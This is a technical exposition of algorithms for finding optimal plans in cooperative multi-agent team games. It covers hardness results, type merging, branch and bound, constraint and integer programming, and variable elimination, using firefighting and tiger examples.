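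The earlier result concerns approximation. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof by its new AI model of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces a statement of the conjecture by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz. It concerns lists of equations of the form $x_i - x_j = b_{ij}$, modulo a large enough fixed prime $p$. The conjecture says that even when some assignment is known to satisfy 99 per cent of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1 per cent is NP-hard.

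The equations become a two-agent game if a referee picks one at random and gives agent 1 its first variable and agent 2 its second. The agents score 1 if the difference between their answers is correct. The percentages shift slightly because the agents may use different assignments, but the question is essentially the same. The game is called "unique" because, for each answer one agent gives, exactly one answer by the other succeeds. The colouring game is not unique, because when the agents are given adjacent vertices, two colours are acceptable for each colour the other agent names.

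In a unique game, a perfect plan is easy to find if one exists. The planner guesses the value of one variable, and the equations then determine the others one by one, as in the firefighting example with two actions. If even 1 per cent of the equations must fail, the planner does not know which ones to ignore and can derive wrong values early on. The earlier theorems showed that good approximations are hard to find for two-agent games in general. The new theorem extends this to unique games, even when a nearly perfect plan is known to exist.

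According to Aaronson, the conjecture also implies that for a range of optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a widely used extension of linear programming. A two-agent game with a small fixed number of actions and payoffs of 0 or 1 is closely related to these problems, because each joint type imposes a condition on two choices. The exact limit on how well efficient methods can do depends on the kind of condition.

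The later result, from OpenAI in late October, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this assumption, 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions with three terms each, takes exponential time, at least $2^{\delta m}$ for $m$ variables and some fixed $\delta > 0$. OpenAI's algorithm has a running time that, as Aaronson describes it, grows roughly like $\exp(m/\sqrt{\log m})$. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) wrote about the refutation in a 28 October post on *Computational Complexity*.

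Researchers had used the hypothesis to say how slow any method must be, which NP-hardness alone does not establish. A 3-SAT problem can be translated into a colouring problem of proportionate size, and that into a two-agent game. If the hypothesis had been true, every method for solving two-agent games with three actions would have needed time exponential in the number of types, but this lower bound is now unsupported.

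The new algorithm can decide slightly faster whether a perfect plan exists. With three actions, a planner can use one logical variable for each combination of agent, type and action, $6T$ in all, and write the requirements as conditions with at most three terms. The speedup has no practical value, because the algorithm is faster than listing all $3^{2T}$ joint policies only when $T$ is about 290 or more, and both methods then need more than 10²⁷⁰ steps. This estimate takes the formula at face value, with natural logarithms and no hidden constants. The algorithm does not directly apply to finding the best imperfect plan.

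### Teams for which the best plan is easy

Some team problems with infinitely many types and actions are far easier than the finite ones. The best-known case is in Radner's 1962 paper, where actions are real numbers, the cost is a strictly convex quadratic function of them, and all uncertain quantities follow a joint Gaussian distribution. *Team Decision Problems with Convex Quadratic Constraints* (Gattami, 2015) restates Radner's theorem that there is exactly one best joint policy, and that each agent's action in it is a linear function of what that agent observes.

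For example, let $x$ be an unknown quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of two agents observes $y_i = x + v_i$, where the errors $v_i$ are independent and also have mean 0 and variance 1. The agents want their actions to add up to $x$, but large actions are costly, so they minimise

$$E\left[(x - u_1 - u_2)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2\right].$$

Given its observation $y_1$, agent 1's best action is half the expected value of $x - u_2$. It expects both $x$ and agent 2's observation to be $y_1/2$. If both agents follow the rule $u_i = k y_i$, then $k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{k}{2}\right)$, so $k = 1/5$. The expected cost is 0.6, compared with 1 if neither agent acts. By Radner's theorem, no other pair of rules, however complicated, has as low an expected cost. For twenty agents with one observation each, the planner solves twenty linear equations, whereas a game with twenty agents,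 each with just three types and three actions, has 4 × 10²⁸ joint policies.

Gattami gives a geometric proof. The best linear plan is the one closest to what the team would do with full information, where the cost function defines distance. The difference between the two, weighted by the cost function, is uncorrelated with each agent's observation. For Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so this weighted difference is also independent of any function of an observation, including nonlinear ones. Adding such a function to an agent's rule can therefore only increase the cost.

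Small changes to the problem can make the best rule nonlinear. In an example from Gattami, a single decision maker observes $x$ exactly and wants to keep $u^2$ small, but $u$ must always stay within a given distance of $x$. The best rule keeps $u$ at zero while $x$ is small and otherwise moves it just far enough to meet the constraint. If the constraints are quadratic and need to hold only on average, linear rules are best again in the Gaussian case, and semidefinite programming finds them.

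The theorem also fails if one agent's action affects what another observes. In a problem posed by Hans Witsenhausen, the cost is quadratic and the uncertainty is Gaussian, but the second agent observes a noisy result of the first agent's action. Saldi and colleagues noted in 2019 that the optimal strategy was still unknown. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) proved that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete, and offered this as an explanation for why attempts to solve it by computer had failed.

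A planner can give a finite game some of the missing convexity by changing the payoff. *Regularized Stochastic Team Problems* (Saldi, 2020) lets agents randomize and adds a term that rewards them for spreading their choices over several actions. Under stated conditions, the changed game has only one agent-by-agent optimum, which is also its best plan, and improving one agent's policy at a time leads to it. The paper also bounds how much the team loses by using this plan in the original game. The added term cannot be arbitrarily small, though. Two people who meet in a corridor have two equally good plans, both keeping left or both keeping right, and a slight reward for randomizing still leaves two optima. A reward large enough to leave only one makes them choose sides at random, so they collide half the time.

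## Solving a small game exactly

Although the problem is NP-hard, a planner can find the best joint policy of a small game, and how small the game must be depends on the method. If two agents each have three actions and 20 types, comparing every joint policy would take about 150,000 years at a billion additions per second. A simple change to the enumeration reduces this to about 70 minutes. Before enumerating, it is worth checking whether the game can be made smaller.

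### Merging types

A planner can sometimes treat two types of one agent as a single type. The two must imply the same beliefs about the other agents' types and the same payoffs. If $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the types of all agents except $i$, then the types $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$ meet this condition when

$$\Pr(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i) = \Pr(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i') \quad\text{and}\quad u(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}, a) = u(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}, a)$$

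for every $\theta_{-i}$ and every joint action $a$.

To see why merging loses nothing, fix the other agents' policies $\beta_{-i}$ in any way at all. At type $\theta_i$, the action $a_i$ then has the expected payoff

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} \Pr(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)\, u\big(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}, (a_i, \beta_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big).$$

Every term is the same for $\theta_i'$, so an action that is best at one type is also best at the other. If a best joint policy prescribes different actions at the two types, the planner can copy one action to the other type without lowering the value. Some best joint policy therefore prescribes the same action at both types, so the planner can merge them and search a smaller game. To merge them, the planner adds their entries in the table of contributions.

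*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to games that arise inside Dec-POMDPs, which are team problems with many steps, a hidden changing state and private observations. In one example, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Each agent listens twice, each time hearing the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. An agent learns the same from hearing "left, right" as from hearing "right, left". Either way, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and the other agent's four possible histories have probabilities of about 37, 13, 13 and 37 per cent. Merging the two histories reduces each agent's types from four to three and, with three actions per agent, reduces the number of joint policies from 6,561 to 729. After ten rounds of listening, only the number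 of times an agent has heard "left" matters, so its 1,024 types become 11.

No types can be merged in the firefighting game. The probability that agent 2 sees flames is 32 per cent if agent 1 sees flames and 24 per cent if agent 1 does not. Agent 1 takes the same action at both types in the best joint policy, so merging its types would have done no harm, but the planner cannot know this before solving the game. Merging agent 2's types, which would force it to ignore its observation, would lower the best achievable value from 3.10 to 3.05.

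A small change to the problem can also break exact equality. If the agents in the tiger problem heard slightly better on the second try than on the first, "left, right" and "right, left" would no longer be equivalent. But merging nearly equivalent types loses little value. Suppose that, whatever the other agents do, the expected payoff of each action differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between types $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$. Then using the best action for $\theta_i$ at both types lowers the value by at most $2\varepsilon \Pr(\theta_i')$. In a Dec-POMDP, where the payoffs of the game for each step are only estimates, Oliehoek and colleagues warn that such a bound guarantees nothing about the quality of the whole plan.

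The check compares every pair of types of each agent, which takes time polynomial in the number of types, so a planner risks little by trying it. The savings vary widely. In a 20-step problem about robots that collect rubbish, merging reduced the last step's game from about 275 billion joint types to an average of no more than four. In a four-step version of the tiger problem, it cut the search time from 563 seconds to 0.27. In a four-step firefighting problem with two agents and three houses, there was nothing to merge, and the search took 951 seconds instead of 1,002.

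### Leaving one agent out of the enumeration

Once the game is as small as merging can make it, the planner can enumerate the policies of all agents but one. The last agent's policy does not need enumerating, because its best response is easy to compute. With the other policies fixed, the value splits into one part for each type of agent $n$:

$$V(\beta) = \sum_{\theta_n} \left[ \sum_{\theta_{-n}} C_\theta\big(\beta_{-n}(\theta_{-n}), \beta_n(\theta_n)\big) \right].$$

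The part in brackets depends on only one of agent $n$'s choices, its action at $\theta_n$, so the planner can pick the best action for each type separately. This takes $A$ comparisons per type instead of $A^T$ for the whole policy. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* uses essentially the same quantity, the payoff an agent expects at one type given the others' policies, to characterise the solution of an identical-payoff game.

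In the firefighting game, agent 1 has four policies. For each policy, agent 2 compares its two houses once for flames and once for no flames. The numbers in brackets are the summed contributions for the better house and the worse house.

| Agent 1's policy | Agent 2 sees flames | Agent 2 sees none | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always H2 | H3 (0.880, 0.780) | H2 (2.220, 1.520) | 3.10 |
| H1 on flames, otherwise H2 | H3 (0.839, 0.809) | H2 (2.241, 1.391) | 3.08 |
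| H2 on flames, otherwise H1 | H2 (0.601, 0.511) | H2 (1.649, 0.359) | 2.25 |
| Always H1 | H2 (0.630, 0.470) | H2 (1.670, 0.230) | 2.30 |

The planner finds the best plan after looking at four policies instead of sixteen joint policies.

In general, brute force evaluates $A^{Tn}$ joint policies, each of which takes $T^n$ additions. Using best responses leaves $A^{T(n-1)}$ combinations, each of which takes about $A\,T^n$ additions, so the work falls by a factor of $A^{T-1}$. For two agents with three actions and 20 types, that is a factor of more than a billion. The planner can reduce the work by roughly another factor of $T$, and cut the 70 minutes to a few minutes, by changing one action at a time between combinations so that most terms in the sums stay the same.

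The method soon becomes impractical. With 30 types per agent, even the best-response version would need more than 17 years without the special ordering. The method also helps little with many agents, since the speedup does not grow with $n$. For ten agents with three actions and three types, the speedup is only a factor of 9, which reduces the time from nearly 400 years to about 43.

Leaving one agent out of the enumeration works best when that agent knows much more than the others. Suppose each agent has two actions, agent 1 has four types and agent 2 has a thousand. If the planner enumerates agent 1's 16 policies and computes agent 2's best response to each, solving the game takes about 128,000 additions. Enumerating agent 2's 2^1000 policies instead would be infeasible, so the planner should always leave out the agent with the most policies.

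### Branch and bound

Both kinds of enumeration spend as much time on absurd plans as on promising ones. In the firefighting game, a planner can see from a single row of the table that agent 2 should not leave house 2 when nobody sees flames. Branch and bound uses such observations to discard whole groups of plans at once. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2010), in *Heuristic Search for Identical Payoff Bayesian Games*, introduced a version for cooperative Bayesian games, which they later called BaGaBaB (Bayesian game Branch and Bound). It builds a joint policy one joint type at a time:

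1. Put the joint types in some order and start with a plan that decides nothing.
2. Take the partial plan with the highest upper bound and extend it to the next joint type, making one new partial plan for each joint action that agrees with its earlier choices.
3. Give each new plan an upper bound: the contributions of the joint types it has decided, plus the largest possible contribution of each undecided one.
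4. Repeat until the plan with the highest bound is complete. Along the way, discard any partial plan whose bound is below the value of a complete plan already found.

Step 2 requires agreement because an agent's action may depend only on its own type. The upper bound drops this requirement for the undecided joint types, as if the agents could pool their information there. No completion of the partial plan can exceed this bound, so the search never discards the best plan.

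Before any joint type is decided, the bound for the firefighting game is the pooled value, 3.121. Suppose the search begins with the joint type in which neither agent sees flames. The other three joint types can contribute at most 0.248 + 0.471 + 0.632 = 1.351.

| Joint action when neither sees flames | Contribution | Most the rest can add | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2, H2 | 1.770 | 1.351 | 3.121 |
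| H2, H3 | 1.208 | 1.351 | 2.559 |
| H1, H2 | 1.199 | 1.351 | 2.550 |
| H1, H3 | 0.047 | 1.351 | 1.398 |

If agent 2 goes to house 3 in this case, the value is at most about 2.56. Any complete plan worth more, such as always staying at house 2 (worth 3.00), rules out that choice. The last three rows of the table represent twelve of the sixteen joint policies, which the search never has to evaluate individually.

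The search continues from the first row with the joint type in which only agent 2 sees flames. Agent 1 must stay at house 2, so only agent 2 has a choice. Going to house 3 keeps the bound at 3.121, while staying lowers it to 3.059. The search follows the higher bound to the joint type in which only agent 1 sees flames. If agent 1 goes to house 1, the bound remains 3.121, and if it stays, the bound drops to 3.100.

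All four choices are now settled, and they determine what the agents do when both see flames. The plan with the bound of 3.121 is worth 3.080, because it sends both agents away from house 2 in that case. The plan with the bound of 3.100 is worth exactly 3.100. No remaining bound is higher, so this plan is optimal. The search has completed only two of the sixteen joint policies.

The order of the joint types affects the amount of work but not the answer. If the search had begun with the case where both agents see flames, the four bounds would have been 3.121, 3.112, 3.083 and 3.080. All four exceed 3.05, so a plan worth 3.00 or 3.05 would not have ruled any of them out. It makes sense to start with joint types where a wrong action greatly reduces the expected value, and these are usually the likely ones.

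A planner can also tighten the bound by giving each undecided joint type the best action that agrees with the choices already made. If agent 2 goes to house 3 on seeing no flames and agent 1 stays, the case in which only agent 1 sees flames can contribute at most 0.312, not 0.471. The bound falls from 2.559 to 2.400, which in this case is the exact value of the best plan that includes these choices. The tighter bound takes a little longer to compute, but it is usually worth the extra time when the search tree is large.

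Some planners for multi-step problems also need a game's second-best and third-best plans. Oliehoek and colleagues modified BaGaBaB to return plans one by one in decreasing order of value. The search must then keep partial plans that it would otherwise discard, so it uses more memory. In the firefighting game, the second-best plan, with a value of 3.08, is for both agents to go where they see flames. Using the payoff table in the 2011 article by Oliehoek and colleagues gives 3.05 for the second-best plan, because the table has 2.032 instead of 2.957 for the case in which both agents see flames and both leave. The state probabilities and payoffs in the same article give 2.957. The best plan is the same with either number.

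### How much faster branch and bound is

Oliehoek and colleagues report speedups over earlier methods of up to three orders of magnitude on synthetic random games, and up to ten orders of magnitude on games that arise inside Dec-POMDPs. With a speedup of ten orders of magnitude, a game that BaGaBaB solves in a millisecond would take the slower method almost four months. These are the best cases, and the difference between the two kinds of game matters more than either number. A likely reason is that the types in a Dec-POMDP are histories of observations, and some combinations of these are far more probable than others, which need not be true in a random game. In the tiger problem, the probabilities of the joint types range from 0.016 to 0.261. A few decisions then account for most of the value, and the bounds drop quickly after a bad one.

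Oliehoek and colleagues used the modified BaGaBaB inside a larger planner to generate each game's plans one at a time instead of listing them all. This cut the search time on the four-step firefighting problem, where merging had not helped, from 951 seconds to 1.

Branch and bound does badly when pooling information would be worth a lot to the team, because the bound is then far too optimistic. The colouring game is an extreme case. Its pooled value is 1 on every graph, so a partial plan keeps a bound of 1 until it first fails at some joint type. On four vertices, all connected to each other, the best value is 14/16. A partial plan that has failed only once still has a bound of 15/16, and the search must expand every such plan before it can stop. A large graph has exponentially many of them. Best-first search also keeps all open partial plans in memory, which may run out. In such cases the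 bookkeeping can make BaGaBaB slower than brute-force enumeration, whereas variable elimination, an exact method that removes one choice at a time, is never slower, as Oliehoek and colleagues note.

### Weighted constraints

A planner can state the game as a weighted constraint satisfaction problem instead of writing a special search program. In such a problem, each variable has a finite list of options, certain combinations of options have costs, and the task is to minimize the total cost. Each type of each agent becomes a variable whose options are that agent's actions, and each joint type becomes a constraint on the variables of the types in it. The cost of a joint action is the amount by which its contribution falls short of the largest one in its row. The firefighting game has four variables and four constraints, and its best plan has a cost of 3.121 − 3.100 = 0.021.

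Kumar and Zilberstein used such a formulation in 2010 for a step in Dec-POMDP planning that amounts to solving a collection of cooperative Bayesian games. Their solver also uses branch and bound, but it gets better bounds by moving costs between constraints that share a variable.

The firefighting game shows why this helps. Consider what agent 1 does when it sees flames. If it stays at house 2, the team loses at least 0.021 in the case where agent 2 sees none. If it goes to house 1, the loss depends on what agent 2 does on seeing flames:

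- If agent 2 goes to house 3, the team loses 0.041 when both see flames.
- If agent 2 stays, the team loses only 0.009 in that case, but at least another 0.062 when agent 2 alone sees flames.

The loss is therefore at least 0.021 whatever agent 1 does, so no joint policy is worth more than 3.100. BaGaBaB's initial bound is higher, at 3.121, because it treats each joint type separately. The improved bound here equals the value of the best plan, which proves the plan optimal without any search.

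Moving costs around does not help with the colouring game. Every colour for one vertex is compatible with some colour for each neighbour, so no single choice has an unavoidable cost and the bound stays at 1. The approach also becomes awkward with more than two agents, because each constraint then involves one variable per agent. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that the bound Kumar and Zilberstein use restricts their method to two agents.

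### Mixed-integer linear programs

The game can also be written as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $x_i(\theta_i, a_i)$ be 1 if agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ at type $\theta_i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $y(\theta, a)$ indicate whether the team takes joint action $a$ at joint type $\theta$. The program is

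$$\max \sum_{\theta}\sum_{a} C_\theta(a)\, y(\theta, a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a_i} x_i(\theta_i, a_i) = 1, \qquad \sum_{a_{-i}} y\big(\theta, (a_i, a_{-i})\big) = x_i(\theta_i, a_i), \qquad y \geq 0,\; x_i \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of the other agents. The first constraint gives each type exactly one action. The second makes the joint action at every joint type match the agents' individual choices. Only the $x$ variables have to be whole numbers, because once they are fixed, the constraints force each $y$ to be 0 or 1 as well.

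A solver first lets the $x$ variables be fractions. This gives an ordinary linear program, which it can solve efficiently, and the solution's value is an upper bound. If some $x$ is fractional in the solution, the solver splits the problem into two, one with that variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and continues by branch and bound. Fractional solutions allow more than private randomizing does. With two agents, they are exactly the non-signalling patterns of Saldi and colleagues, so this bound too is 1 for every colouring game. In the firefighting game the bound is 3.10, and the solver does not need to branch.

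The main attraction is that good general-purpose solvers exist, and one that runs out of time can still return its best plan and an upper bound, so the planner knows the most a better plan could gain. For two agents with three actions and 50 types each, the program has 300 yes-or-no variables and 22,500 continuous ones. A solver can load a program of this size, but whether it finishes depends on how close the fractional bound is to the true value. For ten agents with three actions and three types each, the program has only 90 yes-or-no variables but about 3.5 billion continuous ones, one for each entry of the payoff table.

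## Splitting the payoff among small groups of agents

The exact methods described so far start from the full payoff table, which has about 3.5 billion entries for ten agents with three actions and three types each. To handle larger teams, a planner must avoid writing out this table. This is often possible because in many teams each agent's work directly affects only a few others. For example, two firefighters at opposite ends of a street never fight the same fire.

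### A payoff that is a sum

Oliehoek and colleagues call this property *agent independence*. It means that the team payoff is a sum of *local payoff functions*, each of which depends on the types and actions of only a few agents:

$$u(\theta, a) = \sum_{e} u^e(\theta_e, a_e).$$

The *scope* of $u^e$ is the set of agents it depends on, and $\theta_e$ and $a_e$ are their types and actions. The largest scope contains $k$ agents. A cooperative Bayesian game with such a payoff is a *cooperative graphical Bayesian game*. Its description consists of the local payoff functions and, for each of them, the probabilities $\Pr(\theta_e)$ of the local joint types.

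The value of a joint policy splits in the same way. Agents outside a scope affect neither the local payoff nor the actions inside the scope, so the planner can sum over their types in advance. This leaves one local value for each local payoff function:

$$V(\beta) = \sum_e V^e(\beta_e).$$

Here $\beta_e$ stands for the policies of the agents in the scope, and $V^e(\beta_e)$ is the expected local payoff when those agents follow these policies.

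The payoff can still be split when an agent outside a group knows something relevant to that group's payoff. If fires spread along the street, flames at house 4 make a fire at house 2 more likely, so an agent who sees house 4 but cannot reach house 2 has information about the payoff there. The agents who can reach house 2 cannot react to this information, so the planner can average the payoff at house 2 over what the outside agent might see.

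To find the split in a real problem, a planner can list everything that earns the team a payoff and ask which agents can affect each item. Oliehoek and colleagues do this for three agents and four houses in a row. Agent 1 can go to house 1 or 2, agent 2 to house 2 or 3, and agent 3 to house 3 or 4. Each house has its own payoff:

| House | Agents who can affect its payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 |
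| 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 |

The payoff for house 1 depends only on agent 1, who is already in the scope for house 2, so the planner can add the two payoffs without enlarging any scope. It can likewise add the payoff for house 4 to the payoff for house 3. This leaves two local payoff functions, one for agents 1 and 2 and one for agents 2 and 3. With two actions and two types per agent, they need 2 × 16 = 32 entries, compared with 64 for the full table.

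The saving grows quickly with the number of agents. For 20 agents in a line with three actions and three types each, where only neighbours interact, the planner needs 19 tables of 81 entries, or 1,539 numbers instead of about 10¹⁹.

Splitting the payoff does not always help. In the original two-agent firefighting game, the payoffs for the three houses all fit into the scope of agents 1 and 2, so splitting them saves nothing. In Arrow's example of managers who supply a joint product, output equals the smallest amount that any of them delivers. This payoff depends on every manager, so $k$ equals $n$ however the planner arranges the other terms.

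### How this differs from a graphical game

The word "graphical" has another meaning in game theory. Kearns, Littman and Singh introduced graphical games in 2001 in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*. Each player in such a game is a vertex in a graph and has its own payoff table, which covers only that player and its neighbours. If the graph is a tree, their algorithm computes equilibria in time polynomial in the size of these tables.

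Representing a team problem as a graphical game does not shorten its description. All team members share the same payoff, so every player who affects it would be a neighbour of all the others. Splitting the common payoff into a sum saves space in a team problem, whereas the individual payoffs in a graphical game need not be split any further.

A planner can still convert a team problem into a graphical game by giving each agent the sum of the local payoffs that involve it, but the tables may become much larger. In the line of 20, an agent in the middle shares a table of 81 entries with each of its two neighbours, 162 entries in all, but its individual payoff depends on three agents and needs a table of 9³ = 729 entries. An agent who shares a local payoff with each of the 19 others would need a table of 9²⁰ entries.

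The conversion also replaces the goal of finding an optimal team plan with that of finding an equilibrium. When an agent changes its policy, its individual payoff changes by exactly as much as the team's, because the agent has no effect on the other local payoffs. The equilibria of the converted game are therefore the agent-by-agent optima of the team problem, and an algorithm that finds one may return a poor plan.

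### Removing one agent at a time

*Variable elimination*, also called non-serial dynamic programming, uses the split to find the best joint policy. It treats each agent's whole policy as one variable. The planner removes one agent at a time and, for each combination of policies its neighbours might follow, records the best value the removed agent can add.

For example, suppose each house in the line of three agents and four houses burns independently with probability 1/2. As before, the team gets 2 for the first agent at a burning house and 1 more for a second. Each agent watches the house to its right, so agent 1 watches house 2, agent 2 watches house 3 and agent 3 watches house 4. Agents 1 and 3 see correctly with probability 0.9, but smoke lowers this probability to 0.6 for agent 2.

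Each agent has four policies. It can always go left, always go right, go right only if it sees flames ("react"), or go left only if it sees flames ("reverse"). The first local value covers houses 1 and 2 and depends on the policies of agents 1 and 2.

| Agent 1's policy | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right | Agent 2: react | Agent 2: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
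| Right | 1.500 | 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| React | 1.950 | 1.400 | 1.675 | 1.675 |
| Reverse | 1.550 | 0.600 | 1.075 | 1.075 |

For example, suppose agent 1 reacts and agent 2 always goes left. Agent 1 is at house 1 half the time, which earns 0.5 on average. Agent 2 earns 1 on average at house 2. With probability 0.45, house 2 is burning and agent 1 sees the flames, so it joins agent 2 there, which adds 0.45. The total is 1.95.

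To remove agent 1, the planner takes the maximum of each column. The maximum is 2.000 if agent 2 always goes left, 1.400 if it always goes right and 1.675 for either of its other policies. The planner also records the policy of agent 1 that gives each maximum, which is to always go left if agent 2 always does and to react otherwise.

Next, for each policy of agent 3, the planner adds the record to the second local value, which covers houses 3 and 4, and picks agent 2's best policy. If agent 3 reacts, the four sums are as follows.

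| Agent 2's policy | Record from agent 1 | Houses 3 and 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.000 | 1.400 | 3.400 |
| Right | 1.400 | 2.150 | 3.550 |
| React | 1.675 | 1.850 | 3.525 |
| Reverse | 1.675 | 1.700 | 3.375 |

The planner therefore records 3.550 for this policy of agent 3, with "right" as agent 2's reply. It records 3.000 if agent 3 always goes left, 3.400 if it always goes right and 2.750 if it follows the "reverse" policy. The largest of the four, 3.550, is the value of the game.

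The planner then reads the plan backwards, starting with agent 3, which reacts to what it sees. Agent 2's recorded reply is to ignore its own poor view and always go right, to house 3. Agent 1's recorded reply to agent 2's strategy is to react to what it sees.

The order of these choices matters. The largest number in agent 1's record, 2.000, occurs when agent 2 always goes left, but a planner who fixed that policy immediately could reach at most 3.400. Variable elimination avoids this mistake by keeping a reply for every policy of agent 2 until it has taken houses 3 and 4 into account.

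With three agents, the planner compares 36 sums instead of 64 joint policies. In the line of 20 agents with 27 policies each, the planner compares 27 × 27 = 729 sums for each of the 19 removals, or about 14,000 in total. Computing the local values also takes about 125,000 additions. By comparison, the team has 4 × 10²⁸ joint policies.

### Induced width

Removing an agent can link others that were not directly linked before. Guestrin, Koller and Parr's *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* gives an example with four agents in a ring, where agent 4 shares one local payoff with agent 2 and another with agent 3. Agent 4's best choice depends on what both of them do, so its record has an entry for each combination of their actions. After agent 4 is removed, agents 2 and 3 share a term, although they shared none before.

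The *induced width* of an order of removal is the largest number of variables that any one record depends on. (Some authors also count the variable being removed, which adds one.) The induced width is 1 for the line and 2 for the ring. If each agent has $M$ policies and the induced width is $w$, the largest record has $M^w$ entries, and computing it takes about $M^{w+1}$ comparisons. The table below shows the smallest achievable width for 20 agents with 27 policies each, if every local payoff involves two agents.

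| Who interacts | Payoff entries | Induced width | Largest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in a line | 1,539 | 1 | 27 |
| Neighbours in a ring | 1,620 | 2 | 729 |
| Neighbours in a 4-by-5 grid | 2,511 | 4 | 531,441 |
| Every pair | 15,390 | 19 | about 2 × 10²⁷ |

The last row shows why the method fails on dense graphs. The game itself fits on a few dozen pages, but eliminating the first agent leaves a record that depends on all 19 others. Large sparse graphs can also be a problem. In a 10-by-10 grid, every agent has at most four neighbours, but the best elimination order has width 10, and a record of 27¹⁰ numbers would take up about 1,600 terabytes.

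### Choosing the order

A bad removal order can make an easy problem hard. Suppose one dispatcher shares a local payoff with each of 19 firefighters, who do not interact directly. If the planner removes the firefighters first, each record depends only on the dispatcher, and the width is 1. If it removes the dispatcher first, the resulting record depends on all 19 firefighters.

The smallest induced width over all orders is the *treewidth* of the graph, and computing it is NP-hard. Bonnet's *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* (2024) proves that even approximating it to within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard. The best polynomial-time method the paper lists may overestimate a treewidth of $w$ by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{\log w}$. The paper also shows that exact computation takes exponential time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, but that bound lost its support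 when the hypothesis was refuted, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

Agents spread over a map often form a planar graph, one that can be drawn without crossing edges. *Treedepth is NP-Hard on Planar Graphs of Maximum Degree 3* (2026) lists as an open question whether a polynomial-time method can find the treewidth of such graphs. A related measure, branchwidth, is easy to compute for them and differs from treewidth by a factor of at most 3/2. Even that difference can matter here because the record's size grows exponentially with the width. On the 10-by-10 grid, using an order of width 15 instead of 10 would increase the record from 2 × 10¹⁴ entries to 3 × 10²¹.

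The difficulty of finding a good order matters less than these results suggest. Bonnet lists exact methods that run in time polynomial in the size of the graph when the treewidth is small and fixed. They become slow when the treewidth is large, but variable elimination would then be too slow even with the best order. Simple rules can also be used to choose an order. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) sorts the agents by their number of neighbours, and *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming* (2015) notes that effective rules of this kind exist in practice. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2003) points out that for some problems every order is bad, so no rule can help.

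### The cost of many types

Splitting the payoff removes the exponential dependence on the number of agents when the width is small. The exponential dependence on the number of types remains, because each variable is a whole policy and can take $A^T$ values. The effect for the line of 20 agents with three actions is as follows.

| Types per agent | Payoff entries | Policies per agent | Sums per removal |
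|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,539 | 27 | 729 |
| 10 | 17,100 | 59,049 | about 3.5 billion |
| 20 | 68,400 | about 3.5 billion | about 10¹⁹ |

A planner can save some of this work by computing agent 1's best response to each policy of agent 2, as in a two-agent game, instead of listing agent 1's policies. The same shortcut does not work for agent 2, because the record left by this computation has one number for each whole policy of agent 2, and that number does not split into a part for each of agent 2's types.

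The shortcut helps most in the dispatcher's team, because it applies to all 19 firefighters. Suppose everyone has two actions, the dispatcher has three types and each firefighter has a thousand. The planner lists the dispatcher's eight policies and computes the firefighters' best responses to each, which takes fewer than a million additions. The shortcut helps less in a long line, because most agents have a record attached by the time the planner reaches them, so the planner must list all their policies.

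Games with an induced width of 1 can still be NP-hard when the number of types can grow, because they include the NP-hard two-agent games. Splitting each local value further by local joint type changes the graph, but these games remain NP-hard.

### Describing the types

A short list of payoffs helps little if the probabilities take up too much space. Twenty agents with three types each have about 3.5 billion joint types, but for the line, the planner needs only the probabilities for neighbouring pairs, which are 19 tables of nine numbers each.

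Computing one entry of these tables from the full distribution means adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of the other 18 agents' types, about 387 million. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore assume that the distribution has a compact form from which the local probabilities are easy to compute, such as a suitable Bayesian network. A Bayesian network gives the probabilities of each variable conditional on a few others. If each agent's type depends directly only on the type of the agent before it, 174 numbers describe the whole distribution, and the planner can compute the pair probabilities by working through the agents in order.

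A planner who writes the local tables by hand must make them consistent. Neighbouring tables must give the same probability for each type of a shared agent. This is enough when the tables form a line, but not when they form a loop. Suppose three agents each see flames half the time, and in the table for each pair, the two agents always see different things. The tables give the same probabilities for each agent taken alone, yet no joint distribution fits them, because at least two of the three agents must always see the same thing.

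A compact distribution over types is necessary to write the game down, but it is not enough. If the types of 20 agents are independent, 60 numbers describe their distribution, but a payoff that does not split still needs about 10¹⁹ entries. Even if the payoff also splits, the game can be hard to solve because the graph is dense or the agents have many types.

### Interchangeable agents

If every firefighter can go to every house, each house's payoff involves the whole team, so there is no agent independence to use. The payoff may still have a short description if it has *anonymity*, meaning that it depends only on how many agents go to each house, not on which ones. With 20 agents and three houses, there are about 3.5 billion joint actions, but if the state of the houses is known, 21 numbers per house, one for each count from 0 to 20 agents, are enough to give the payoff.

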